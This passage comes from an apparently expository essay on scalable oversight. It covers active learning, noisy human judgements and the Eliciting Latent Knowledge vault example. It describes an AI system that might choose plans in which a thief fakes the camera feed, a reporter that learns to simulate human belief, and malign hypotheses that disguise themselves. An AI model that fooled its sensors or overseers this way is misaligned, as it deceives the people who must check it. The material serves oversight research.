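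A simpler check needs only one answer per question. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes grouping predictions by their variance as well as their average, then comparing the average prediction in each group with people's answers. For example, a predictor might give 50% to both emails like A and emails like B, but with different variances. If people approve 40% of the first and 60% of the second, the predictor would pass an ordinary calibration test but fail this one. The check can't show whether the variance is right, which still requires pairs of answers to the same question.

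### Language models and their own answers

Shared mistakes remain a problem for ensembles of language models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divide a model's avoidable loss into a visible part, which averaging the ensemble's predictions would remove, and an invisible part, which remains because the members share it. They estimated both parts for 72 pairs of public models and found that both shrink as models grow, the invisible part faster. Their fitted curves for Qwen models imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the visible part by about 24% and the invisible part by about 47%. Disagreement therefore captures a larger share of the uncertainty in larger models, though never all of it. Models that share more of their training disagree less, so copies that split off late in training make a poor ensemble.

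Other researchers also ask for a second answer, but take the first one from the model itself. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts a method of this kind to computer programs. The model writes several programs for a task, then writes more with one of the earlier programs added to the prompt. The method groups equivalent programs and calculates the mutual information between successive responses. It treats a strong dependence as a sign of the model's uncertainty about what to write.

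This takes no human time, but the dependence may arise because the model is repeating a program in its prompt. Johnson and colleagues' network learned from real pairs how much one person's answer should affect its prediction of another's, but an ordinary language model has not been trained to do this. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measures the effect by forcing the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to one question, such as whether chess is physically demanding, and then recording how its probabilities change for a different question about the same subject. It uses 3,600 ordered pairs of questions, and the two conversations in each comparison differ only in the one-word forced answer. Because the researchers chose that answer, it contains no new evidence about what people think. A change in the model's next answer is therefore not enough to show that a human judgement would be informative.

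### What pairs can do against a malign hypothesis

Johnson, Ahdritz, Ciosek and their colleagues studied ordinary errors. Applying their results to Christiano's conditions is a separate step, and the reasoning in the rest of this discussion is not theirs.

Paired predictions can be used with an opaque predictor because they need only its outputs. They require few assumptions about the human beyond the independence of the two answers. The amount of computing is modest, at two predictions for each of the day's 100,000 questions. An exact mixture needs no extra human time because the second answer is only hypothetical, but a trained network needs real pairs. At one judgement a day, collecting the 20,000 pairs that Ciosek and colleagues used would take about 110 years, so the designers would have to rely on existing records.

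The guarantees for trained networks are too weak to rule out rare errors. Johnson and colleagues prove that the predicted and true probabilities differ by √(V/β) or more on at most a fraction β of questions. To cover one question in 100,000, β must be 0.00001. Even if V is only 0.0004, the bound is then 6.3, which excludes nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Similarly, if a network treats one dangerous question the same as 99,999 harmless ones, it can be completely wrong about the dangerous one while its average for the group is off by only 0.001 percentage points.

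An exact mixture avoids this averaging, but the proof about covariance assumed that every hypothesis treats the two answers as independent. A malign hypothesis doesn't have to. Suppose the intended hypothesis has a weight of 1/4 and is certain that the human will say no. The malign hypothesis has the other 3/4 and predicts pairs as follows:

| | Both yes | Yes, then no | No, then yes | Both no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
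| Intended hypothesis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Malign hypothesis | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Predictor's output | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The output is exactly what a fair coin would produce and what the predictor gives for email A. Its covariance is zero, so the designers would see no reason to ask the human. Yet a single "no" from the human would have reduced the malign hypothesis's weight from 3/4 to 1/2, and the expected information gain is 0.31 bits. The malign hypothesis loses no weight for false predictions about a second answer that nobody will collect. This is Christiano's original difficulty, which also involves predictions that people never check.

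Longer sequences make the disguise harder to maintain. The intended hypothesis is certain that three people would all say no, so the predictor must give that result a probability of at least 1/4, whatever the malign hypothesis predicts. Three tosses of a fair coin would all come up tails only 1/8 of the time. If the intended hypothesis had a weight of 1/1024, the designers would need predictions of 11 answers. If it also gave each "no" a probability of only 60%, they would need several hundred, and the predictor would have to combine its hypotheses exactly over the whole sequence, which no trained network is likely to do reliably. Pairs are therefore a good way to separate ignorance from noise, but they don't provide the worst-case guarantee that Christiano asked for.

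### Finding one error in an enormous tree

Scoring every question is feasible when there are 100,000, but not when there are roughly 10³⁰, as in the second version of Christiano's problem. He calls this version tree-structured because each answer depends on the answers to smaller questions.

In his example about counting 100-bit primes, the true total is about 9 × 10²⁷, of which about 3 × 10²⁶ begin with 100100. Suppose the predictor would answer 10⁴⁰ for that group. At each level above, it predicts the total a person would get by adding up the system's answers, including this error. The user therefore receives an answer of about 10⁴⁰, although there are fewer than 10³⁰ numbers with 100 bits.

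Self-prediction, which Christiano hoped would help to find bad answers, is also what carries them upwards.

Christiano raised this problem in reply to Taylor's proposal in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. Her system checks each question as it arrives, but most questions in the tree never arrive, even though the result depends on them. Taylor answered with a procedure for finding the error. It assumes that a person who receives a question X either answers it or writes two further questions, Y and Z. One helper answers Y. Another receives Z together with the answer to Y, and this helper's reply becomes the answer to X. The system then compares its predictors as follows:

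1. Compare their answers to X. If they agree, there is nothing to find.
2. If they disagree, compare their predictions of what the person does on receiving X. If these differ, put X to a real human.
3. If they are the same, compare the predictors' answers to Y. If these differ, start again with Y in place of X.
4. If the predictors agree about Y, the disagreement must come from the last helper. Start again with that helper's question.

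For the primes, a good predictor and a bad one give different totals at the top of the tree, but both predict that the person would split the question. The procedure follows the disagreement down through 10, 100, 1001 and 10010. At 100100, the good predictor predicts that the person will split the question again, while the bad one predicts an immediate answer of 10⁴⁰. Asking a human this one question will show which is right. Even if the error were near the bottom of the tree, finding it would take only a few hundred comparisons. If the predictors give definite predictions and one of them is always right, each judgement removes at least one of the others, so n predictors need at most n − 1 judgements however large the tree is.

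The procedure finds only disagreements that change the top-level answer. It would miss two errors that cancel out, or an error in a branch that today's question doesn't use. Christiano's version is stricter, because he counts a day as potentially bad if the predictor would answer any question in the tree badly. The procedure also needs separate predictors to compare. A single opaque predictor gives only one answer at each step, so the designers have no disagreement to follow.

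Taylor assumed that every question in the tree is safe to show to a human. If a question is unsafe, she argued, most ways of asking it inside the tree are probably unsafe too, so the designers shouldn't build a tree that contains it. Christiano agreed and withdrew his objection. Taylor also withdrew part of her criticism of his original plan. She had been imagining far more questions, and accepted that active learning would work with 100,000.

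Christiano still wanted to construct problematic questions before they came up. Taylor's procedure can't do this alone because it starts from a question someone has already posed. Christiano suggested that designers might force the constructed questions to resemble ones that will occur, but he thought this was tricky and left it unresolved.

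## When the human's answer is noisy or wrong

A human may answer even the right question wrongly because she misreads an email, presses the wrong button or believes a false picture. Designers can allow for occasional slips by asking more often, but this doesn't help with a mistake she would make every time. In one important case, her answer reliably favours the wrong hypothesis.

### How many answers are enough

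Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in terms of **odds**, the weight of one hypothesis divided by the weight of another:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio.

The **likelihood ratio** is the probability of the answer under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For example, the human's "yes" to the tank under cloud had a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.01 = 99, which raised the tank rule's odds from 1/9 to 11.

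Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight, and the designers want odds of 999 to 1 before they act on either. If people answer this kind of question correctly 99.9% of the time, one judgement is enough, because its likelihood ratio is 0.999/0.001 = 999. If people are right only 90% of the time, each answer multiplies or divides the odds by 9. Three answers favoring the same hypothesis give odds of 729 to 1, which is not quite enough, and four give 6,561 to 1.

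A wrong answer cancels a right one, so the designers need four more right answers than wrong ones. This lead grows by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per judgement on average, so reaching four takes about 4/0.8 = 5 judgements.

| Chance that an answer is correct | Factor per answer | Lead needed for 999 to 1 | Average number of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 18 | 90 |
| 75% | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 90% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
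| 99% | 99 | 2 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1 | 1 |

This way of deciding when to stop is the **sequential probability ratio test**, which Abraham Wald (1945) published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The designers first choose two error rates, a for rejecting the intended hypothesis when it is right and b for accepting it when it is wrong. They then multiply the likelihood ratios of all the answers so far. If the product reaches (1 − a)/b, they accept the intended hypothesis. If it falls to a/(1 − b), they reject it. Otherwise they ask again. When both error rates are 0.1%, the two limits are 999 and 1/999.

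Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error rates as low as the sequential test's needs fewer observations on average. In the 90% case, the sequential test ends after four answers about two thirds of the time, and it picks the wrong hypothesis about once in 6,562 tests. A fixed-size panel deciding by majority vote would need 13 people to be as reliable.

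The two limits need not be symmetrical. Losing the intended hypothesis may be much worse than keeping a wrong one for longer, so the designers could require a lead of eight answers against the intended hypothesis before rejecting it. The chance of wrongly rejecting it then falls to about 1 in 43 million. The test still takes about five judgements when the intended hypothesis is right, and about ten when it is wrong.

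Wald's product leaves out the starting weights, so designers who want particular final odds have to include them. If the intended hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1024, it needs a lead of seven to reach odds of 999 to 1, which takes about nine judgements.

The designers also have to know how often the human answers correctly. If they assume 99% when the true figure is 90%, they will stop at a lead of two and choose the wrong model 1.2% of the time, about 120 times as often as they expect. They can estimate her accuracy by including some questions whose answers they already know.

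### Mistakes that people share

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if mistakes are independent. Nowak assumes this in his analysis of unreliable answers, where each repetition of a question has a fresh chance of error. People's mistakes are often not independent. If the overseer rejects an email because she has forgotten the phone call it refers to, she will reject it again tomorrow. A second person with the same incomplete file will probably reject it too.

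Suppose one question in 20 is misleading, so that 90% of answers to it are wrong, while 90% of answers to any other question are right. The designers don't know which questions are misleading. A net lead of four answers to one question then has a likelihood ratio of

(0.95 × 9⁴ + 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 9⁴) ≈ 18.9,

compared with 6,561 if every mistake were independent. However many more people answer, the ratio can never exceed 0.95/0.05 = 19, because the designers can't rule out that the question is misleading.

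Asking once about each of several situations is better than repeating questions. A single answer is then right 86% of the time and has a likelihood ratio of about 6. Four answers that agree give odds above 999 to 1, and reaching a net lead of four takes between five and six judgements on average. With repeated questions, at least three questions would each need a clear lead, which takes about five judgements per question. Repetition also exposes more people to a question that may be harmful.

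This works only if the hypotheses differ in several situations that mislead people for different reasons. If a malign hypothesis differs from the intended one in only one situation, the designers have only one question to ask and would have to establish the answer another way.

### Deleting a hypothesis or lowering its weight

The voting rules for Christiano's problem drop a hypothesis as soon as a human contradicts it. This is the fastest method if the human is always right, but any wrong answer permanently removes the intended hypothesis. Kosoy's rule needed about 107 judgements in the example with m = 0.01. If each answer is right 90% of the time, the chance that the intended hypothesis survives all 107 is about 1 in 79,000. Even at 99.9% accuracy, the rule has a 10% chance of dropping it.

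The alternative to deleting a contradicted hypothesis is to lower its weight. Suppose the intended hypothesis and one rival start with equal weight, the first answer is wrong, and the next five are right. Deletion would remove the intended hypothesis after the first answer. If each answer instead changes the odds by a factor of 9, the odds in favour of the intended hypothesis are 1 to 9 after the first answer and 6,561 to 1 after the sixth.

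Nowak compares two ways of making generalised binary search tolerate wrong answers. The first is to ask each question several times, take the majority answer and delete the hypotheses that contradict it. The second is to ask each question once, multiply the weight of every hypothesis that agrees with the answer by 1 − β, and multiply the other weights by β. To keep the update from being too aggressive, β must be larger than the human's error rate. For an error rate of 10%, Nowak's best guarantee comes from β = 0.25. Each answer then reduces the weight of the hypotheses that contradict it by a factor of 3 relative to those that agree, compared with a factor of 9 if β were set to the error rate itself.

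Suppose the designers want a 99.9% chance of finding the right hypothesis among 1,024, which ten correct answers would be enough to tell apart. Nowak's formula for repeated questions guarantees this with 58 answers to each question, or 580 in all. His formula for lowering weights guarantees it with 139 answers in all, provided the questions can always be arranged so that good splits exist. Both figures are upper limits, and either method would usually need far fewer answers.

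*Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) describes multiplying weights in this way as the typical technique for searching with unreliable answers. The technique can also work when the mistakes are not random. *An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* (2020) studies a search for one hidden point in a network, and proves that a version of the technique finds the point whenever the wrong answers stay below a set share of the total, even if an adversary chooses which answers are wrong.

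Lowering weights is therefore the better choice for anyone who can afford to keep running the doubtful hypotheses. But neither method helps if the right hypothesis was never on the list. Nowak suggests a safeguard that divides the judgements into three equal parts:

1. Use the first part for the search, and note which hypothesis it selects.
2. Use the second part for random questions, and note which hypothesis makes the fewest mistakes on them.
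3. Use the last part for random questions on which these two hypotheses disagree, and keep the one that does better.

With n judgements, the expected error rate of the final choice is at most √(3/n) above that of the better candidate. For 300 judgements, that is 10 percentage points. This bound protects against a poor search, but a rare, disastrous mistake barely changes an average error rate.

### When the human's answer favours the wrong hypothesis

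The methods so far treat a wrong answer as an accident. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where the wrong answer is predictable. An AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. It considers plans too complicated for people to follow, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted video people would approve.

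In some of these plans, a thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a false picture of it. To predict that picture, the system must in some sense have worked out that someone will tamper with the camera. The designers want it to reveal this, so they train an additional part of the network, the **reporter**, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Two hypotheses about how to answer fit the easy cases equally well:

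- The **direct translator** takes what the system has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
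| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

The direct translator is the intended hypothesis. Suppose each hypothesis starts with half the weight and gives its predicted answer a probability of 0.99. The first two situations leave the weights unchanged. The faked video has an expected information gain of 0.92 bits, so a method that selects for disagreement between the hypotheses would choose it. The human watches the video and says yes. The odds for the direct translator fall from 1:1 to 1:99, which nearly eliminates it.

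More judgements make this worse. If five people watch the same video and the designers treat their answers as independent, the odds fall to about 1 in 9.5 billion. The sequential test would stop after two answers and accept the human simulator.

This would be the correct result if the aim were only to predict what people will say, as in Christiano's 2016 problem, because the human simulator predicts the answers better. But a system that chooses plans by predicted approval could then favor plans that fake the video.

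The designers could avoid the problem by asking only about situations that people can judge correctly. The two hypotheses then give the same answers, so no judgement can separate them, and the result depends on which one training favours. Christiano and colleagues considered this the more fundamental difficulty. They thought some ways to reduce or tolerate mistakes in the data were promising, but they knew of no training method certain to favour the direct translator.

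The starting weights determine how many mistaken answers it takes to put the wrong model ahead. If the direct translator began with 2²⁰ times the weight of the human simulator, it would still be ahead after three mistakes like the one above, since 99³ is just under 2²⁰, but not after a fourth. If it began with less weight than the simulator, even perfect answers would not put it ahead. Christiano and colleagues think the translator could begin with less weight, because a model of how people interpret a video may be simpler than a translation of everything the system has worked out.

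### Establishing the truth another way

One reply, which Christiano and colleagues consider, is to get the answer from a trusted person who operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching the video. For example, there might be 100 weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator knows the diamond has gone and supplies the answer "no". The odds now move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of the direct translator.

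Designers can also establish the truth by waiting or paying. They could open the vault the next morning or pay for an independent inspection. An email assistant's designers could wait to see whether a customer had paid. One checked answer may be worth a long wait or a large expense, since any number of unchecked answers would mislead the designers. The check must not rely on anything the system can tamper with, and they still need to find cases where the truth differs from what people believe.

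However, a third hypothesis, which simulates a very careful person who checks all 100 weaknesses, could pass all of these tests. It would agree with the operator about number 9 but miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. To rule it out, the designers would need a checked case of a trick that even their best investigators could not have understood from the evidence. If the theft leaves an empty stand, a physical inspection could provide such a case, but only after the system has used such a trick somewhere the designers can safely inspect.

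Christiano and colleagues support having many independent sensors, but they don't want safety to depend on them. A sufficiently capable system might fool every sensor, and trying to stay ahead of one's own system by adding more is dangerous.

### Giving the human more help

If the human answers wrongly because she lacks information, another AI system could help her find it. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a critic to point out ways her answer might be wrong. If the critic points out that a shadow in the video falls the wrong way, she can say she isn't sure, and the designers can discard the question. The odds then stay at 1 to 1 instead of falling to 1 to 99. Christiano and colleagues also suggest finding the few answers that most affect how the reporter behaves in doubtful cases and having people recheck them.

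These measures need a very low rate of confident mistakes. If the direct translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, the error rate should be well below one in 10,000. If it takes a billion, the rate should be about one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues don't think such confidence is extraordinary when someone is pointing out the possible errors, but they hadn't tested this.

A more ambitious plan is to use AI assistants to teach people everything the system knows about the vault. This fails if the system learned its knowledge in a form that takes much more compute to explain than to use. For example, training a network to predict how a protein folds may take far less compute than training one that can also explain why. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief", and then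 they still couldn't say whether the diamond was in the room.

People who each understand only part of the problem can also help. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks that no single expert can solve, and collects weak signals from specialists in narrow fields. In its tests on finance and medical questions, this feedback could support an accurate evaluation of an AI system. If 18 specialists all agree, their mistakes are independent, and each answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their answers together are enough for odds of 999 to 1. But if no field covers the transistor trick, every specialist will accept the same false picture.

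### Modelling what the human believed

The designers can also leave the mistake in the data and interpret it correctly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only moved in front of the ball, but people rated it well because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle. A system that accounted for this mistaken belief could conclude that people value grasping the ball rather than a hand in front of it.

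Their theory describes each outcome by a list of features. For feature k, let f_k be how strongly it is really present, b_k how strongly the human believes it is present, and r_k how much she values it. Then

her rating = Σ_k b_k r_k, and the true value to her = Σ_k f_k r_k.

The designers use the ratings and her beliefs to solve for r, then apply r to the real features. Suppose that in the vault she values the diamond's presence at 10 and tampering at −5.

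| Outcome | Really present | She believes is present | Her rating | True value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Diamond | 10 | 10 |
| A thief takes it and visibly breaks the camera | Tampering | Tampering | −5 | −5 |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Tampering | Diamond | 10 | −5 |

The first two rows determine both values, and these give the right result for the third row even though she rated it wrongly. Without the second row, she would never have believed that tampering was present, so her ratings would fit any value for tampering, including a high one. Lang and Forré give a similar example with a programmer who misses a security flaw in some code. Her ratings show that she dislikes such flaws only once she also rates code where she notices one.

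They prove that the ratings determine the true value of every outcome whenever each outcome's real features are a weighted sum of the lists of features the human has believed outcomes to have. The human can misjudge many outcomes, but she has to recognise each kind of problem at least once. The ratings don't determine the value of a problem that nobody ever notices, such as the transistor trick.

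The method also needs the "Really present" column, so someone must know that the thief faked the video, which is what the reporter was supposed to reveal. If the designers give the direct translator a perfect model of human beliefs, it too will predict that people say yes to the faked video. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the human's answer can't favour the human simulator, but it can't favour the direct translator either.

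Lang and Forré propose to get the missing column from a large AI model, in four steps:

1. Give the model full information about an outcome and take its internal numbers as the real features.
2. Produce a second version of the model that understands only what the human understands, and take its internal numbers as her beliefs.
3. Train a simple weighted sum of the second version's numbers to predict her ratings.
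4. Apply the same weights to the first version's numbers.

Lang and Forré's proposal assumes that human concepts correspond to weighted sums of the model's internal numbers, and they cite some evidence for this from research on how language models work internally. Making the second version is harder. They suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable copy from earlier in training. But a model told to answer like a human may still represent the truth internally, so its numbers might not match the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they had not tested it when they wrote the paper.

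*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a related problem, in which systems learn from people's preferences when part of the situation is hidden, including the user's goals and how she interprets what she sees. A system that estimates the hidden part can tell apart histories that look the same. Whether it then learns her preferences more accurately depends on how good those estimates are and on the data available.

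Designers can partly check a model of human beliefs by staging faked videos, using the model to predict what people will say about them, and then asking people. A wrong prediction reveals a fault in the model before anyone relies on it. But this tests the model only on tricks the designers know how to stage.

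## What experiments with trained models show

Choosing questions well can save more human judgements when the questions that reveal a wrong model are rarer. If two rules with definite answers disagree on a share q of the questions, random checking takes 1/q judgements on average to find a question that separates them, while a perfect method of choosing takes one. Choosing can therefore reduce the number of judgements by at most a factor of 2 if the rules disagree on half of the questions and 20 if they disagree on 5%, compared with 100,000 in Christiano's problem.

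Most researchers have run their experiments near the low end of this range, where random choice is hard to beat.

### Pictures that fit two rules

In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) started with networks pretrained on large, general collections of pictures or text. They fine-tuned a network on a few labelled examples, then picked the unlabelled examples for which the network's most likely answer had the lowest probability. They labelled these, fine-tuned the original pretrained network on the larger set, and repeated the process. For comparison, they trained other networks on randomly chosen examples.

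The clearest test uses Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with digitally altered backgrounds, in which a network must tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, so a network can do well on them by looking for water. Only half of the backgrounds match in the test pictures. A second set, Treeperson, works the same way: pictures with people usually show buildings, and pictures without people usually show trees. The other two sets test the network on wildlife cameras and reviewers that were not in its training data.

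| Data | Task | Accuracy gained over random choice | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | 11 points | 5 times fewer |
| iWildCam | Animal species | 9 points | 1.8 times fewer |
| Treeperson | Is there a person? | 2 points | 1.6 times fewer |
| Amazon | Stars in a product review | 1 point | 1.3 times fewer |

On the mismatched Waterbirds pictures, accuracy rose by about 25 points.

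This method uses only the network's output, which generally can't be used to tell an ambiguous picture from one that separates two rules. It probably works here because people seldom disagree about which kind of bird a picture shows. If a network has learned something about both birds and backgrounds, a duck on land gives it conflicting evidence, so its probability falls towards one half. The method picked mismatched pictures much more often than random choice did.

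Networks without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their examples, and some did worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could identify the bird and the background much more accurately from a pretrained network's internal numbers than from those of a network without pretraining, which may explain the difference. Even with pretraining, choosing examples did no better than random selection on tissue samples and satellite photographs, and sometimes did worse. Both are very unlike the pictures used in pretraining, and a rare and dangerous situation might be too.

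They then varied the share of matching backgrounds from 50% to 95%. The advantage over random choice grew as mismatched pictures became rarer, which fits the 1/q calculation. But even at 95%, one picture in 20 was mismatched, and the method can only choose from pictures already in the collection.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis, which trains heads to disagree, on a harder version of Waterbirds. They removed every picture whose background didn't match the bird from the labelled data, so the background predicted the label perfectly. After training, they obtained labels for the unlabelled pictures on which the two heads' predictions differed most, and kept the head that got more of them right.

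The main measure was accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, while choosing between two ordinary networks in the same way gave 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background.

With 4 labels, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. Even when the examples to label were chosen at random, DivDis needed far fewer labels than those methods. Much of the reduction therefore came from having two different rules to compare, and only part of it from choosing which examples to label.

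One chosen label was enough to find the better head on images that each joined a digit to a vehicle, like those of Pagliardini and colleagues. Half of the unlabelled images had mismatched halves, so random choice would have needed about two labels on average if each head had followed its rule exactly. The real heads also made other mistakes, which makes random labels less useful than in that ideal case.

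DivDis did badly on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. A competing method called JTT reached 81.1% when the researchers could tune it with labels for every group. Without those labels, JTT fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

### An agent that asks too late

**Goal misgeneralization** means learning a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. An agent that has done this may not notice when it needs help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied this problem in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running.

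The mentor was a second agent that had trained with the coin in different places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the first agent's action for that step. Trinh and colleagues tried five rules for when to ask, all based on the first agent's action probabilities. One rule, for example, was to ask when no action had a high probability. They ran each rule on 1,000 levels.

All five did better than no help, and about equally well. But the agent mostly asked for help when it reached the wall at the far right, after it had passed the coin.

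The researchers then used software that detects unusual inputs. A detector that examined the agent's internal representation of the screen did clearly better than the five earlier methods, and one that examined the picture on the screen did only slightly better. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, also beat the five methods and roughly matched the detectors. Random questions are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent reaches the coin.

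Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels themselves to decide when the mentor should take over, and both did far better than asking at random. Training on the test levels would be impossible in real use, but the result gives an idea of how much better a rule for asking could be.

| What the controller saw | Asked when the coin was visible | Asked when it was not |
|---|---|---|
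| The picture on the screen | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

The second controller tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Its behaviour suggests that the agent's internal representation contained no information about the coin, which the agent had never needed because running right always earned the reward. A misplaced coin therefore couldn't make the agent uncertain, so a method that relies on the agent's uncertainty would miss it.

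The mentor's answers also never changed what the agent had learned, so the agent would make the same mistake on the next level if it didn't ask in time.

### Learning preferences from comparisons

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and five co-authors trained agents for robotics tasks and video games from people's choices between pairs of short clips. An ensemble of models predicted which clip people would prefer, and the researchers asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. The researchers call this a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse in some tasks. They would have preferred to choose pairs by the expected value of the information from each answer, but left that for later work.

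Later results with simulated robots were also mixed. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that choosing questions by disagreement helped in some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that choosing by disagreement beat random choice in a running task for every number of initial queries tried. The advantage was clearest with 50 initial queries and smaller with 25 or 100. The paper's explanation is that 25 answers are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough to learn the task without careful choice of later questions.

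Picking the most uncertain pairs of clips again brought a modest gain in *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers with conflicting preferences. One version picked these pairs from a pool ten times larger than it needed. Picking pairs at random achieved most of the same performance without the extra computation. With a fixed number of questions, how much behaviour each clip showed mattered more than which clips the teachers saw.

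### Choosing which responses to compare

Chatbot developers face the same choice when they ask people which of two responses is better. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested several ways of picking the pair. For each request, a small language model wrote 100 candidate responses. The ordinary method showed two of the model's responses at random. Two other methods used an ensemble of ten small networks that predicted people's preferences:

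- **Infomax** picks the pair for which the networks' predictions vary most.
- **Double Thompson sampling** picks one network at random and takes its favourite response, then does the same with another random network, and repeats the second draw if both favour the same response.

Suppose ten networks score four responses. Six rank A first and four rank B first. All ten rate C and D as bad, but five predict with certainty that C beats D and five predict the opposite with certainty. The variance of the predictions is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for A against B and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for C against D. Infomax therefore selects C and D for the human to compare, although the chatbot would never use either, while double Thompson sampling selects A and B.

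Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, perhaps for this reason. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 answers to match what the ordinary method achieved with 30,000.

A larger language model trained on real human choices supplied the answers. Its answers were deliberately noisy, and two answers to the same question agreed only 62% of the time on average. If every question were equally noisy, the preferred response would win about 75% of the time, so the sequential test would take about 14 answers per question.

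Asghari and colleagues followed this in 2026 with a larger model and 100 heads. The model wrote sixteen responses to each request, and the method selected for comparison the two that the heads disagreed about most. With fewer than 20,000 answers, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. The standard method collected all its answers about the original model's responses before training the model.

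This tenfold gain reflects more than the choice of pairs, because the new method also updates the language model as answers arrive and adds a small constant to the training signal to stop performance from collapsing. A better comparison is with another version that does both but shows two random responses out of the sixteen. Asghari and colleagues plot that version's results, but they state the gain only against the standard method. They also predict a 1,000-fold gain with a million answers, based on extending a fitted curve to five times as many answers as they had collected. All the collected answers came from a simulated human.

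The rule for choosing pairs is essentially infomax, which fell behind in the earlier experiment. It may do better here because the responses come from a model that keeps improving, so fewer of them are plainly bad and the method wastes fewer questions on pairs like C and D.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for asking about pairs of responses where the better one is still unknown, rather than pairs where the difference in quality is most uncertain. If the difference for one pair is somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5, the range is wide, but the first response is better throughout it. If the difference for another pair is between −0.1 and 0.3, the range is narrow, but either response could be better. Their method would ask about the second pair. They report that it beat existing methods in tests of reward models' accuracy and of the responses those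 models selected.

Near-ties can take many answers to settle. In the standard model of preferences, when two responses' scores differ by 0.1, people choose the better one only 52.5% of the time. Reaching odds of 999 to 1 from that pair alone would take about 1,400 answers. Answers about other pairs reduce that number, but a method that aims to rank every pair correctly may still ask many of its questions about pairs where a mistake does least harm.

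### A negative result for chatbots

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to choosing questions in current chatbot training in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They compared random and active selection of pairs on four models of up to seven billion parameters. AI judges labelled the pairs and measured the **win rate**, the share of comparisons in which the trained model's response beat the original model's.

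Active selection gave no consistent advantage over random choice. On one model, it made no significant difference with a strong open judge and did worse with GPT-5-mini. Each round also took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. In the 1/q calculation, this means q is high in ordinary chatbot training, so choosing pairs can't save many judgements.

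Active selection did have one benefit. On a harmlessness task, Gemma-2B sometimes lost much of its general ability when it trained on random pairs. With one judge, its score on standard tests fell by an average of 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90 because some runs collapsed and others didn't. With active selection, the score rose by an average of 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The differences were much smaller for stronger models. The win rate alone would not have revealed such a collapse, since some models trained with a weak judge won over 90% of comparisons while their test scores fell by more than 10 points.

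This is weaker evidence against choosing by disagreement, because Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method. Their method first picks the requests for which the model's responses vary most, but a model may write varied poems without being unsure which ones people like. It then picks the pairs for which the model implies the largest difference in quality, so it favours pairs in which the model already rates one response clearly higher. Zhao and Jun's method, or one that picks pairs on which an ensemble disagrees, would often choose different pairs.

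### Choosing a clarifying question

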